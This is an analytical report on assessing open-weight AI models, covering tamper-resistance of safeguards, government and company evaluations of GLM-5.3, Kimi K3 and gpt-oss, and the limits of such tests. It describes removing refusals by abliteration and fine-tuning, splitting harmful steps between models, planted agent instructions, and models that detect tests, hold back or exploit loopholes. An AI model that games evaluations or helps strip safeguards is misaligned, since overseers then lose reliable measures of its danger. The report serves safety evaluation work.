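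Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same open-book test. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still help an attacker if the missing facts are online. The researchers argue that the model may add little, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. That argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a plan that combines many papers, which the test didn't cover.

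Teaching the models false information didn't help either. The researchers had another model rewrite the threat documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology made the models better at guessing.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Removing toxic text from training data doesn't reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. The researchers suggest this is because being toxic or complying with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise facts, while scientific ability depends on details found in relatively few documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may be difficult in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering if they learn more from each document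 the filter misses. The filtering method may matter too, since OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini found no clear benefit.

### Relearning or learning anew

Qi and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a defence has removed knowledge or only hidden it. If the knowledge is gone, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some safeguards. Training a TAR model on the method's own harmless retain set restored most of its biosecurity score, and training a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't change the biology scores of models trained on filtered data. The other defences had apparently left the knowledge in the models, while the filtered models had never learned much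 of it.

The difference determines how much training data an attacker needs. A few examples may be enough to recover hidden knowledge, as with the password-locked models, while teaching a model something new takes a large body of good material.

Computing power is a small part of the cost of teaching a model new knowledge. The long attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors, or $68 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier. Making the WMDP test and its datasets cost more than $200,000, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a good set of training documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. At $20,000, the data would cost about 300 times as much as the computing. When a filtered model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the need for data is a more serious obstacle than the number of steps, because an attacker who can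 run 100 steps can easily run thousands more.

It is unclear how much of an obstacle collecting the training data would be for an attacker. WMDP's material is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data, which might be much harder to assemble. But an attacker might get far enough with public papers they haven't checked carefully. The work also has to be done only once if someone shares the result. The researchers didn't publish the documents they had filtered out; doing so would have saved attackers some of the work.

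Assessors could check whether a model has really unlearned something by comparing it with a filtered model. If both have the same design and start at 25%, and the same fine-tuning raises the unlearned model to 60% while the filtered one stays near 30%, the unlearned model is probably recovering knowledge that unlearning left in place. Developers rarely have both models, because making the second means repeating the pre-training.

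### What a durability claim has to state

Ratings for burglary-resistant safes are a useful example of how to describe tamper resistance. As Qi and colleagues point out, a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. People don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. Calling a language model "tamper-resistant" is much less informative unless the developer also specifies the attacker's skill, tools, and time.

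The developer should first identify the types of attack to test, including combinations. A result for full fine-tuning doesn't cover partial fine-tuning, as TAR showed, and neither result covers fine-tuning a model and then giving it the relevant papers. Direct editing of the weights also needs its own test.

The attacker's budget should include data as well as computing power. The number of training steps isn't enough, because 1,000 steps of 64 passages cover as much text as 4,000 steps of 16. Tokens, distinct examples and processor-hours are easier to compare. The developer should also say whether the fine-tuning data contained the knowledge the model was missing, because safeguards resist fine-tuning on harmless text much more easily.

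The number of settings tried matters because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose one setting in ten breaks a defence. If testers choose settings at random, four attempts will all fail 66% of the time, and 40 will all fail only 1.5% of the time. By this standard, the evidence for filtering is weaker than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning might make it seem, since the main fine-tuning result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with partial. As with TAR, the researchers who built the defence also ran the attacks, but their models are public, so outsiders can try more settings.

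Developers should report the model's ability after the most successful attack, not just the average, and measure it in more than one way, because a model that scores low on multiple-choice questions can still give the knowledge in written answers, and a moderate score can come from guessing.

Finally, the claim should include how much the safeguard degrades the model for honest users, measured before any attack and on a wide range of tasks. A safeguard can resist tampering by destroying the model's capabilities, as replacing all the weights with random numbers would. TAR's loss of 10.6 points on the original tests looked tolerable, but its general score in TamperBench was less than half that of the undefended model.

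Even a complete claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning covers only the attacks people had thought of at the time. A developer can release a new model with better safeguards when new attacks appear, but anyone who already has the old weights can keep them and wait for an attack that works.

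## How do other developers, governments and outside testers assess open weights?

Determined attackers can remove most safeguards built into a model's weights, so an assessment of an open-weight model is most useful if the assessors remove those safeguards first. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and then trained the model further in biology and hacking. British and American government testers did less with the Chinese models of 2026, running GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals but did not try to make it better at hacking.

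### What developers test and publish

Zhang groups the usual tests for weapons and hacking risks into three kinds: automated question sets and tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance. A developer can run any of them on the released model or on a modified one. The law mostly leaves that choice to the developer. According to Zhang, rules such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage risk but don't prescribe technical methods. Meta and other companies have published capability thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny, but a threshold alone doesn't specify which version of a model has to stay below it.

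Z.ai's disclosures changed a lot during the summer of 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed what the company had reported about the model, which came out in June. It records no developer results for hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attacks that turn an AI agent against its user. In August, Z.ai published hacking scores for both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also had the new model evaluated by vetted security partners for two weeks before releasing the weights.

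Z.ai also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which developers should assess what capabilities a well-resourced actor could get by fine-tuning the weights. The published scores only measure how well GLM-5.3 hacks after Z.ai's own training, not how well it could hack after an attacker fine-tuned it further.

A developer's claims about its own model also need checking. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test of translating software between programming languages. Z.ai couldn't have trained on that test, because CAISI wrote it and never published it.

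### CAISI downloads the weights but leaves them alone

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved 20% to 80% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, while the two countries' models were close on science questions.

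Much of that evaluation covered risks to DeepSeek's users rather than harm those users might cause. For example, CAISI planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would come across them while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. A company choosing a model needs to know about this weakness, but an attacker with a private copy has no reason to exploit it.

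For its report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its own customers. To check that neither compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American closed models with their filters switched off. It says it did not test any version of a model, open or closed, with the trained refusals removed.

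The table gives some of the scores, in percent. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and CTF-Archive is a set of hard hacking puzzles.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

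Leaving GLM-5.2's refusals in place probably lowered its scores on these hacking tests very little. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 turns. The model seems to react to how a request is worded, and the ExploitBench tasks are worded as technical exercises. The share of questions it answered was already close to 100%, so removing refusals could hardly have raised the result. Domain training or a better scaffold might have, but CAISI's report includes no test of either.

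In biology, CAISI measured only how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. But a model that made up a procedure could score as well as one that knew it. The general science scores don't make up for the missing accuracy measure. GPQA has become too easy to distinguish between these models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss study had already shown that a model can do well on knowledge questions and still be poor at troubleshooting laboratory work.

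CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompting and open-weight models are also vulnerable to abliteration.

### Turning scores into months

To say how far behind a model is, CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a statistical method that comes from exam design. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of Δ points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

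10^(Δ/400)

Suppose one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). A model 400 points higher has ten times those odds, 2.5, and solves the task 71% of the time. A model 100 points higher has odds of about 0.44 and solves it 31% of the time. CAISI then finds the American model with a similar score and notes its release date. GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

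A single number of this kind doesn't show how a model's ability varies from skill to skill. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles but does much worse on exploits. The separate test results are more useful to an attacker who needs one particular skill, and to an assessor imitating that attacker.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 20 days after the weights were released. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

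### What the UK's institute did differently

AISI's July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro covered only hacking, and AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other fields. The study used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier at all four levels. The expert level matters most for a worst case, but it has only eight tasks, so solving one more would raise the score by 12.5 percentage points.

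AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so this was also a test of models as released. Its estimate of the gap assumes that attackers will use them in roughly that form.

Two models with equal scores per attempt can differ in their usefulness to an attacker on a fixed budget, because the cheaper one allows more attempts. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at advertised prices, so about $30 buys two tries with Opus or five with GLM. If each model had a 20% chance per try on a harder task, and the prices stayed in proportion, the Opus user would have a 36% chance of at least one success and the GLM user 67%. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

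### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights were out

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before the planned release of its weights. They had access only to a hosted copy, so they could not alter the weights, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. They based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

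K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It didn't reach the final step, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it for 20 flaws on average. On AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The institutes base their main finding, that K3 performed significantly below the best closed models, on these averages. But one of K3's ten runs completed the entire attack. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. For an attacker who can keep trying, that one complete run matters more than the average. If the true success rate were 10%, another ten runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one complete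 attack.

With one success in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in from start to finish. Four closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

If testing happens before the weights are released, the developer can still change its mind about releasing them, but outsiders can't modify the model unless the developer gives them the weights early. After a release, lack of time is a weaker reason not to test modified versions. CAISI took about three weeks to report on each of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Full domain training would be hard to complete in that time, but removing refusals should be feasible. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals and published the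 results within 32 days of the weights' release.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's assessment on 29 September 2026. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to closed models and has an interest in open ones looking dangerous. It was also calling for regulation and considering a stock-market listing at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. But much of the assessment is easy to check, since anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and run ExploitBench.

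Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it had offered only to selected defenders since April because of the model's hacking ability. This baseline is useful because, unlike OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, it shows how close the open-weight model is to one the tester considers dangerous.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on the 1.5-point difference is about 4.6 points, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. The 410 attempts are probably ten at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws. In that case, GLM-5.3 could have reached 50 successes by exploiting five flaws every time, which would mean it is reliable against a few targets. It could also have exploited all 41 about once in ten attempts, which would mean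 nearly any target is at risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

In Anthropic's second test, a model tries to take full control of an open-source program's execution. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic reads these results as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

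GLM-5.3 very probably can do something that the earlier open-weight models can't, or can do only very rarely, even though it succeeded only four times. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would go to GLM-5.3 by luck about 6% of the time. But Tom's Hardware adds that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero, and with five equally good models, all four successes would go to GLM-5.3 less than 0.2% of the time. GLM-5.3's own success rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

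One of Anthropic's security researchers had GLM-5.3 examine a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in other sessions, Anthropic's researchers used the model to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known browser flaws into a working exploit, which took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40.

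These sessions are the most alarming part of the study and the hardest to generalise from. They are decent evidence about skilled attackers who want to work faster but weak evidence about novices, because the participants were professionals who know where to direct a model and when to step in. Twenty minutes of their attention may achieve much more than 20 minutes of a beginner's. The sessions also had no comparison group working without the model.

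### What removing GLM-5.3's refusals changed

When asked openly for harmful help, the released GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models. Anthropic then abliterated it, which means editing the weights to suppress refusals. Tom's Hardware reports that the refusal rate fell to 6%, and to 14% for the Flash version. According to Kumari, the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

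Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200, while another account puts it at $4,400, for about 2,200 processor-hours. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, while acknowledging that the same abilities help defenders. Earlier open-weight models scored zero, which supports the claim that GLM-5.3 adds to what attackers can do. The study is less convincing about the safeguards, because if removing the refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, training the model to refuse more firmly would have deterred casual users but done little to stop anyone else. Most of the added risk comes from releasing the weights of a model this capable.

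Abliteration isn't meant to add skill, so Anthropic's altered model is a helpful-only model and falls short of the worst case that OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss. An attacker could train GLM-5.3 further on a particular kind of target. Z.ai's success with a month of extra training is a reason to think both that this might work and that Z.ai has already made the easiest gains.

### Irregular's scenarios and the memorised code

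The security company Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

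Closed models did far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. Irregular warns that the tests weren't identical, as the different totals show, so the scores of 23% (three of 13) and 90% (nine of ten) don't give a precise ratio between the models. But a few easier scenarios can't explain a gap this large.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently seen much of the programs' code in training. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for something it had already found. This test was separate from the 13 attack scenarios, so the result doesn't cast doubt on the three that GLM-5.3 completed.

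Planted flaws may be a poor measure of skill, because a model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. Real undiscovered flaws are already in the original, so remembering it wouldn't help in the same way. Cutting off internet access doesn't fix this, because the model can recall the original from its weights. Closed models also did this in Irregular's tests, so the problem may inflate all the scores without necessarily changing the models' ranking.

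In a further test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway. This gives companies that want to use the model a reason to doubt its reliability. It is also a problem for assessors, because a test that checks only the final answer would have counted these runs as successes.

On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also published a detailed report on GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code, which it found to be more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). ExploitBench scores from Z.ai, the model's developer, show about the same ratio, 54.4 to 24.4. The institute's finding gives some outside support to a gain that only Z.ai had reported when the model came out.

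### Which results can be compared

Most of these assessments focus on hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked, and most compare a Chinese model with closed American ones.

| Tester and model | Date | Version tested | Fields | Main comparisons | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | August 2025 | Refusals removed, then domain training | Biology, hacking | Open-weight rivals, o3, human experts | Full paper |
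| CAISI: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Released | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, security | Four American models, including gpt-oss | Report with scores |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Released, compressed | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards | American closed models, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21-page report with methods and scores |
| AISI: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | Released | Hacking | Earlier closed models | Article with charts and costs |
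| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hosted copy, before the weights came out | Hacking | American closed models, GLM-5.2 | Preliminary summary |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Z.ai's own final model | Hacking, coding | GLM-5.2 | Model card |
| CAISI: GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | No modified version reported | Hacking | American models | Assessment |
| Fasano and colleagues (Anthropic): GLM-5.3 and Flash | September 2026 | Released, and with refusals removed | Hacking, refusals | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 | Article with scores |
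| Irregular: GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Released | Hacking, following instructions | Closed models on similar scenarios | Report |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute: GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | No modified version reported | Exploit development | The previous GLM model | Note and detailed report |

Even results from the same benchmark can't always be compared directly. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report, 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and 24.4% according to Z.ai. The three-point spread is about three times the standard error that CAISI gives, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software, which may explain part of the difference.

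The scoring method makes a much bigger difference. Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and reported 12%. Every tester who compared GLM-5.3 directly with GLM-5.2 found a large improvement, but comparing Anthropic's 12% for the newer model with CAISI's 21.4% for the older one would suggest a decline.

Estimates of the lag have the same weakness. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry puts it six to seven months behind. They used different tests, and the starting date is also debatable for a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but didn't offer to the public. CAISI's closed baselines also have their filters switched off, so they represent what those models can do, which is more than most attackers would get from them.

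The most reliable comparisons are between models that one tester ran in the same set-up. In these comparisons, GLM-5.3 is consistently ahead of GLM-5.2, ahead of Kimi K3 in both Anthropic's and Irregular's tests, and level with or behind the best closed models of the spring.

There is much less to compare in biology. OpenAI ran eight biology tests on gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions, but not how accurately, and the British study, Anthropic's benchmarks and Irregular's scenarios all concern hacking. GLM-5.2 scores over 91% on graduate-level science questions, but that doesn't show whether it would do better than gpt-oss did at working out why an experiment failed.

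## Do these tests overstate or understate the real risk?

OpenAI's modified gpt-oss scored about 28% on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix faulty laboratory procedures. Apart from sampling error, this score is a lower bound on what someone could get out of those weights. Researchers running a worst-case test search through possible modifications of a model and can miss the best one, so a higher score, such as 40%, may still be possible.

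In symbols, let A be the set of modifications that attackers could make, T the set that the assessors tried, and c(a) the model's ability after modification a. If T is part of A, then

max c(a) over T ≤ max c(a) over A

Assessors report the highest level of dangerous capability they reached with the fine-tuning methods they tried. If attackers could use the same methods, the real worst case is at least that high, but the assessors don't know how much higher it is. Their result can exceed the real worst case if they use a training method that no attacker could match.

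Random error can inflate the reported score a little, because assessors who test many versions of a model tend to report the best result. Suppose ten versions each have a true accuracy of 60%. On a 108-question test, if their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 67% on average. Assessors should therefore retest the best-scoring version on new questions before they call its score a lower bound.

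### From a lower bound to an estimate of the ceiling

The best result can estimate the ceiling only if the assessors can argue that more effort would have added little. They can support that argument by showing that scores plateaued, or that the same training recovers an ability deliberately hidden in a copy of the model, but a method nobody tried could still do better.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, treats this as a critical blind spot in pre-release testing. A test that finds no danger is still evidence of safety, though not proof, and the evidence is stronger when the test is more likely to detect a dangerous model. Suppose assessors initially think there is a 20% chance that a model could be made dangerous. Finding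 nothing lowers that chance to 7% if their method detects such models 70% of the time, but only to 15% if it detects them 30% of the time. Doing this calculation for gpt-oss requires knowing how often OpenAI's method detects models that could be made dangerous.

A fine-tuned model's score is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, though usually a higher one than the released model's score. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", but the claim about tampering is wrong if taken literally.

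The claim that these tests set an upper limit on risk makes more sense for weaker attackers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. Correlation alone doesn't establish a limit, but someone who can only write prompts will rarely get more out of a model than a team that can retrain it, so the team's result is a reasonable rough ceiling for that person. A better-equipped team, or one with an idea the assessors didn't have, could exceed it.

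People who disagree about whether these tests overstate or understate the risk are often estimating different things, so both sides can be right about the same test. Those who say the tests understate it are mostly concerned with the highest score someone could get from the weights, while those who say the tests overstate it are mostly concerned with what a person could do with a model that gets that score.

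### What the assessors didn't try

Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and uneven, but an attacker would face the same shortage of experts and lack the internal datasets OpenAI used. In biology, even data that OpenAI made specifically for gpt-oss's weakest skill helped little. Ten times as much data might help more, but the results show no sign of a sudden jump. The limited data is a more convincing concern for hacking, where a developer can create large numbers of new exercises with automatic checks, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

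OpenAI's scaffolds were simple too. Its additional methods for hacking helped little, so easy improvements seem to have been scarce in 2025. But none of them divided the work among several agents or combined gpt-oss with other language models. Scaffolding is probably the easiest of these gaps for an attacker to close, since one person can write a better scaffold and everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", where simple changes to a model raise its capabilities far beyond its advertised performance. They say researchers don't understand these well for open-weight models.

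The lack of further pre-training is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI never tested the effect of training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford a great deal of extra pre-training, since $1 million buys 500,000 processor-hours at $2 each, nearly a quarter of the 2.1 million OpenAI used to train the larger model. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini is some evidence that training on ordinary biology documents would not bring quick gains, but it doesn't cover the hazardous documents, which the attacker would still have to collect.

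Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for harm in only two fields, and acknowledge that the model may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure. One such area is large-scale persuasion and manipulation, which Tse and colleagues' framework covers. Many harms in these areas depend more on the model complying with requests than on rare skill, and removing refusals already makes it comply, so domain training might have added little. The lack of measurement is harder to defend, because readers can't tell whether gpt-oss was better at persuasion than the models people already had.

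Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an operation has four steps, and an open-weight model without refusals succeeds at each one half the time. Alone, it completes the operation 6% of the time. A stronger closed model succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time but refuses the remaining step, the only one that looks harmful. An attacker who gives the harmful step to the open-weight model and the others to the closed model succeeds 36% of the time.

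OpenAI partly allowed for this by comparing its open-weight model with o3, but didn't test the two models together. Still, any model without refusals could do the harmful step, so a new open-weight release adds danger here only if it does that step better than the modified models already available.

Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because the weights stay public while training methods and scaffolds improve. This matters less while better open-weight models keep appearing. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to spend months improving gpt-oss's hacking when GLM-5.3 can already build complete exploits. But if governments or developers stopped such releases because they had become too dangerous, the last models released would remain the best ones attackers could download, and attackers might spend years improving them. A model like that needs a much wider safety margin than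 one that competitors will overtake in months, and its developer may not know at release whether better open-weight models will follow.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are in a test and to exploit loopholes in it. A model's score will be too low if it holds back and too high if it exploits a loophole. Fine-tuning on correct answers may stop a model from holding back, as it did in the experiments with locked models. But if assessors use reinforcement learning on a task with a loophole, the training may reward the model for exploiting it.

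### What most attackers can't do

OpenAI's fine-tuning used internal training software that outsiders don't have. It also took so many resources that OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method and results instead of repeating the work. If professional evaluators would have struggled to repeat it before the release, a small criminal group probably would too. But attackers have more time than those evaluators had, and if one capable group shares its model, others can use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

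For gpt-oss, this advantage mattered very little in biology, where the extra training added only 0.6 points on average. An attacker who could only remove the refusals and connect a browser would have come close to OpenAI's result. The advantage would matter more for a model that improved a lot with domain training, because the worst case would then depend on who could do the training.

Large models are also expensive to run, but attackers can buy access from someone who has the hardware. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that earlier research found cybercriminals increasingly using uncensored models to power malicious services.

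### From written answers to laboratory work

The best reason to think that biology tests overstate the risk is that answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing it. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without access to language models. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

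These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. The results show no evidence that the models helped people finish, but they can't rule out that the models doubled the success rate.

It is still evidence against treating written test scores as a direct measure of practical help. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model of the same period, scored more than three times the expert baseline on questions about creating biological threats. If such scores translated directly into practical help, far more than one in twenty of the people with access to models should have completed the sequence.

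The trial is weaker evidence about a worst case in 2026. Its participants used models that had not been maliciously fine-tuned, but the models' age is probably the bigger limitation, because OpenAI's results suggest that biology training would have added little to a 2025 model. In the general and hacking tests of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If the gap was similar in biology, the best open-weight models in autumn 2026 were about as good as closed models from that spring, and much better than any model in the trial.

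The low completion rate is another problem, because a model could help many people through the early tasks without changing the final figure if nearly everyone still failed a later one. The result also doesn't apply to people with training, since a microbiologist stuck on a single step might be able to use advice that a beginner couldn't carry out.

Hacking tests are closer to the real activity than written biology tests are. An exploit that works on a test copy of a program may well work on the same version elsewhere, whereas someone with a correct answer about a laboratory procedure still has to carry it out. Simulated networks without active defenders make attacks look easier than they are. But the argument that written tests exaggerate the danger applies mainly to biology, so a reassuring laboratory trial is no reason to discount a worrying result on exploits.

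### What hindsight can show about gpt-oss

gpt-oss has been public since August 2025, which gave outsiders more than a year to try to beat OpenAI's estimate. To show that it was too low, they would have to train a version that scored clearly higher on the same tests. That is difficult in biology, because OpenAI never published its Tacit Knowledge questions or the weights of its modified model. The hacking challenges are a better place to look, since OpenAI took them from public competitions. Even so, an outside team would have to allow the same number of attempts and block the same kinds of websites, or a higher score might only reflect an easier test.

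OpenAI also ran a public red-teaming challenge, which asked people to find previously unreported problems with the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. The worst-case estimate concerned how much skill further training could add to the larger model, so finding many serious flaws in the smaller one, or none, would not test that estimate.

If outsiders achieved a higher score with the same model, that would show that the tests understated the risk. The absence of higher scores would be much weaker evidence that they didn't, because a successful attacker might not publish the result and honest developers have since had stronger models to work on. A developer with a reason to keep improving a model can move it well past its first test results within months, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, though few attackers have Z.ai's resources.

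Researchers also can't judge how reliable the method is from one model. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. To learn whether such estimates usually fall short by 2 points or by 20, researchers would need estimates for several models, each followed by a serious outside attempt to get a higher score.

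### Evidence of actual misuse

In October 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published the second edition of a benchmark that tests whether AI models will help with terrorism. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the organisation gave 627 requests to 134 models. Eighty-one models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. All 13 abliterated models failed. One small Llama model's safety score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after abliteration, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

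These results measure whether a model answers, not how well it answers. According to CBS News, the organisation cautions that its benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could use the answers. A small abliterated model that answers every question may answer many of them badly.

The benchmark also gives a reason not to attribute all the danger to abliteration. A user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, while one who claimed to be a safety researcher got one 16.9% of the time. Because an attacker can pose as a researcher, comparing an abliterated model with an ordinary one whose user admits to being a terrorist exaggerates how much removing refusals adds to the risk.

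Tech Against Terrorism called the first edition, from July 2026, a conservative floor and concluded that the real-world risk is higher, because the test used single questions in English and covered only 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. Follow-up questions and other languages would probably uncover more unsafe answers, so the argument is good on that point, but it is weaker for harm, which also depends on whether the answers are correct and whether anyone acts on them.

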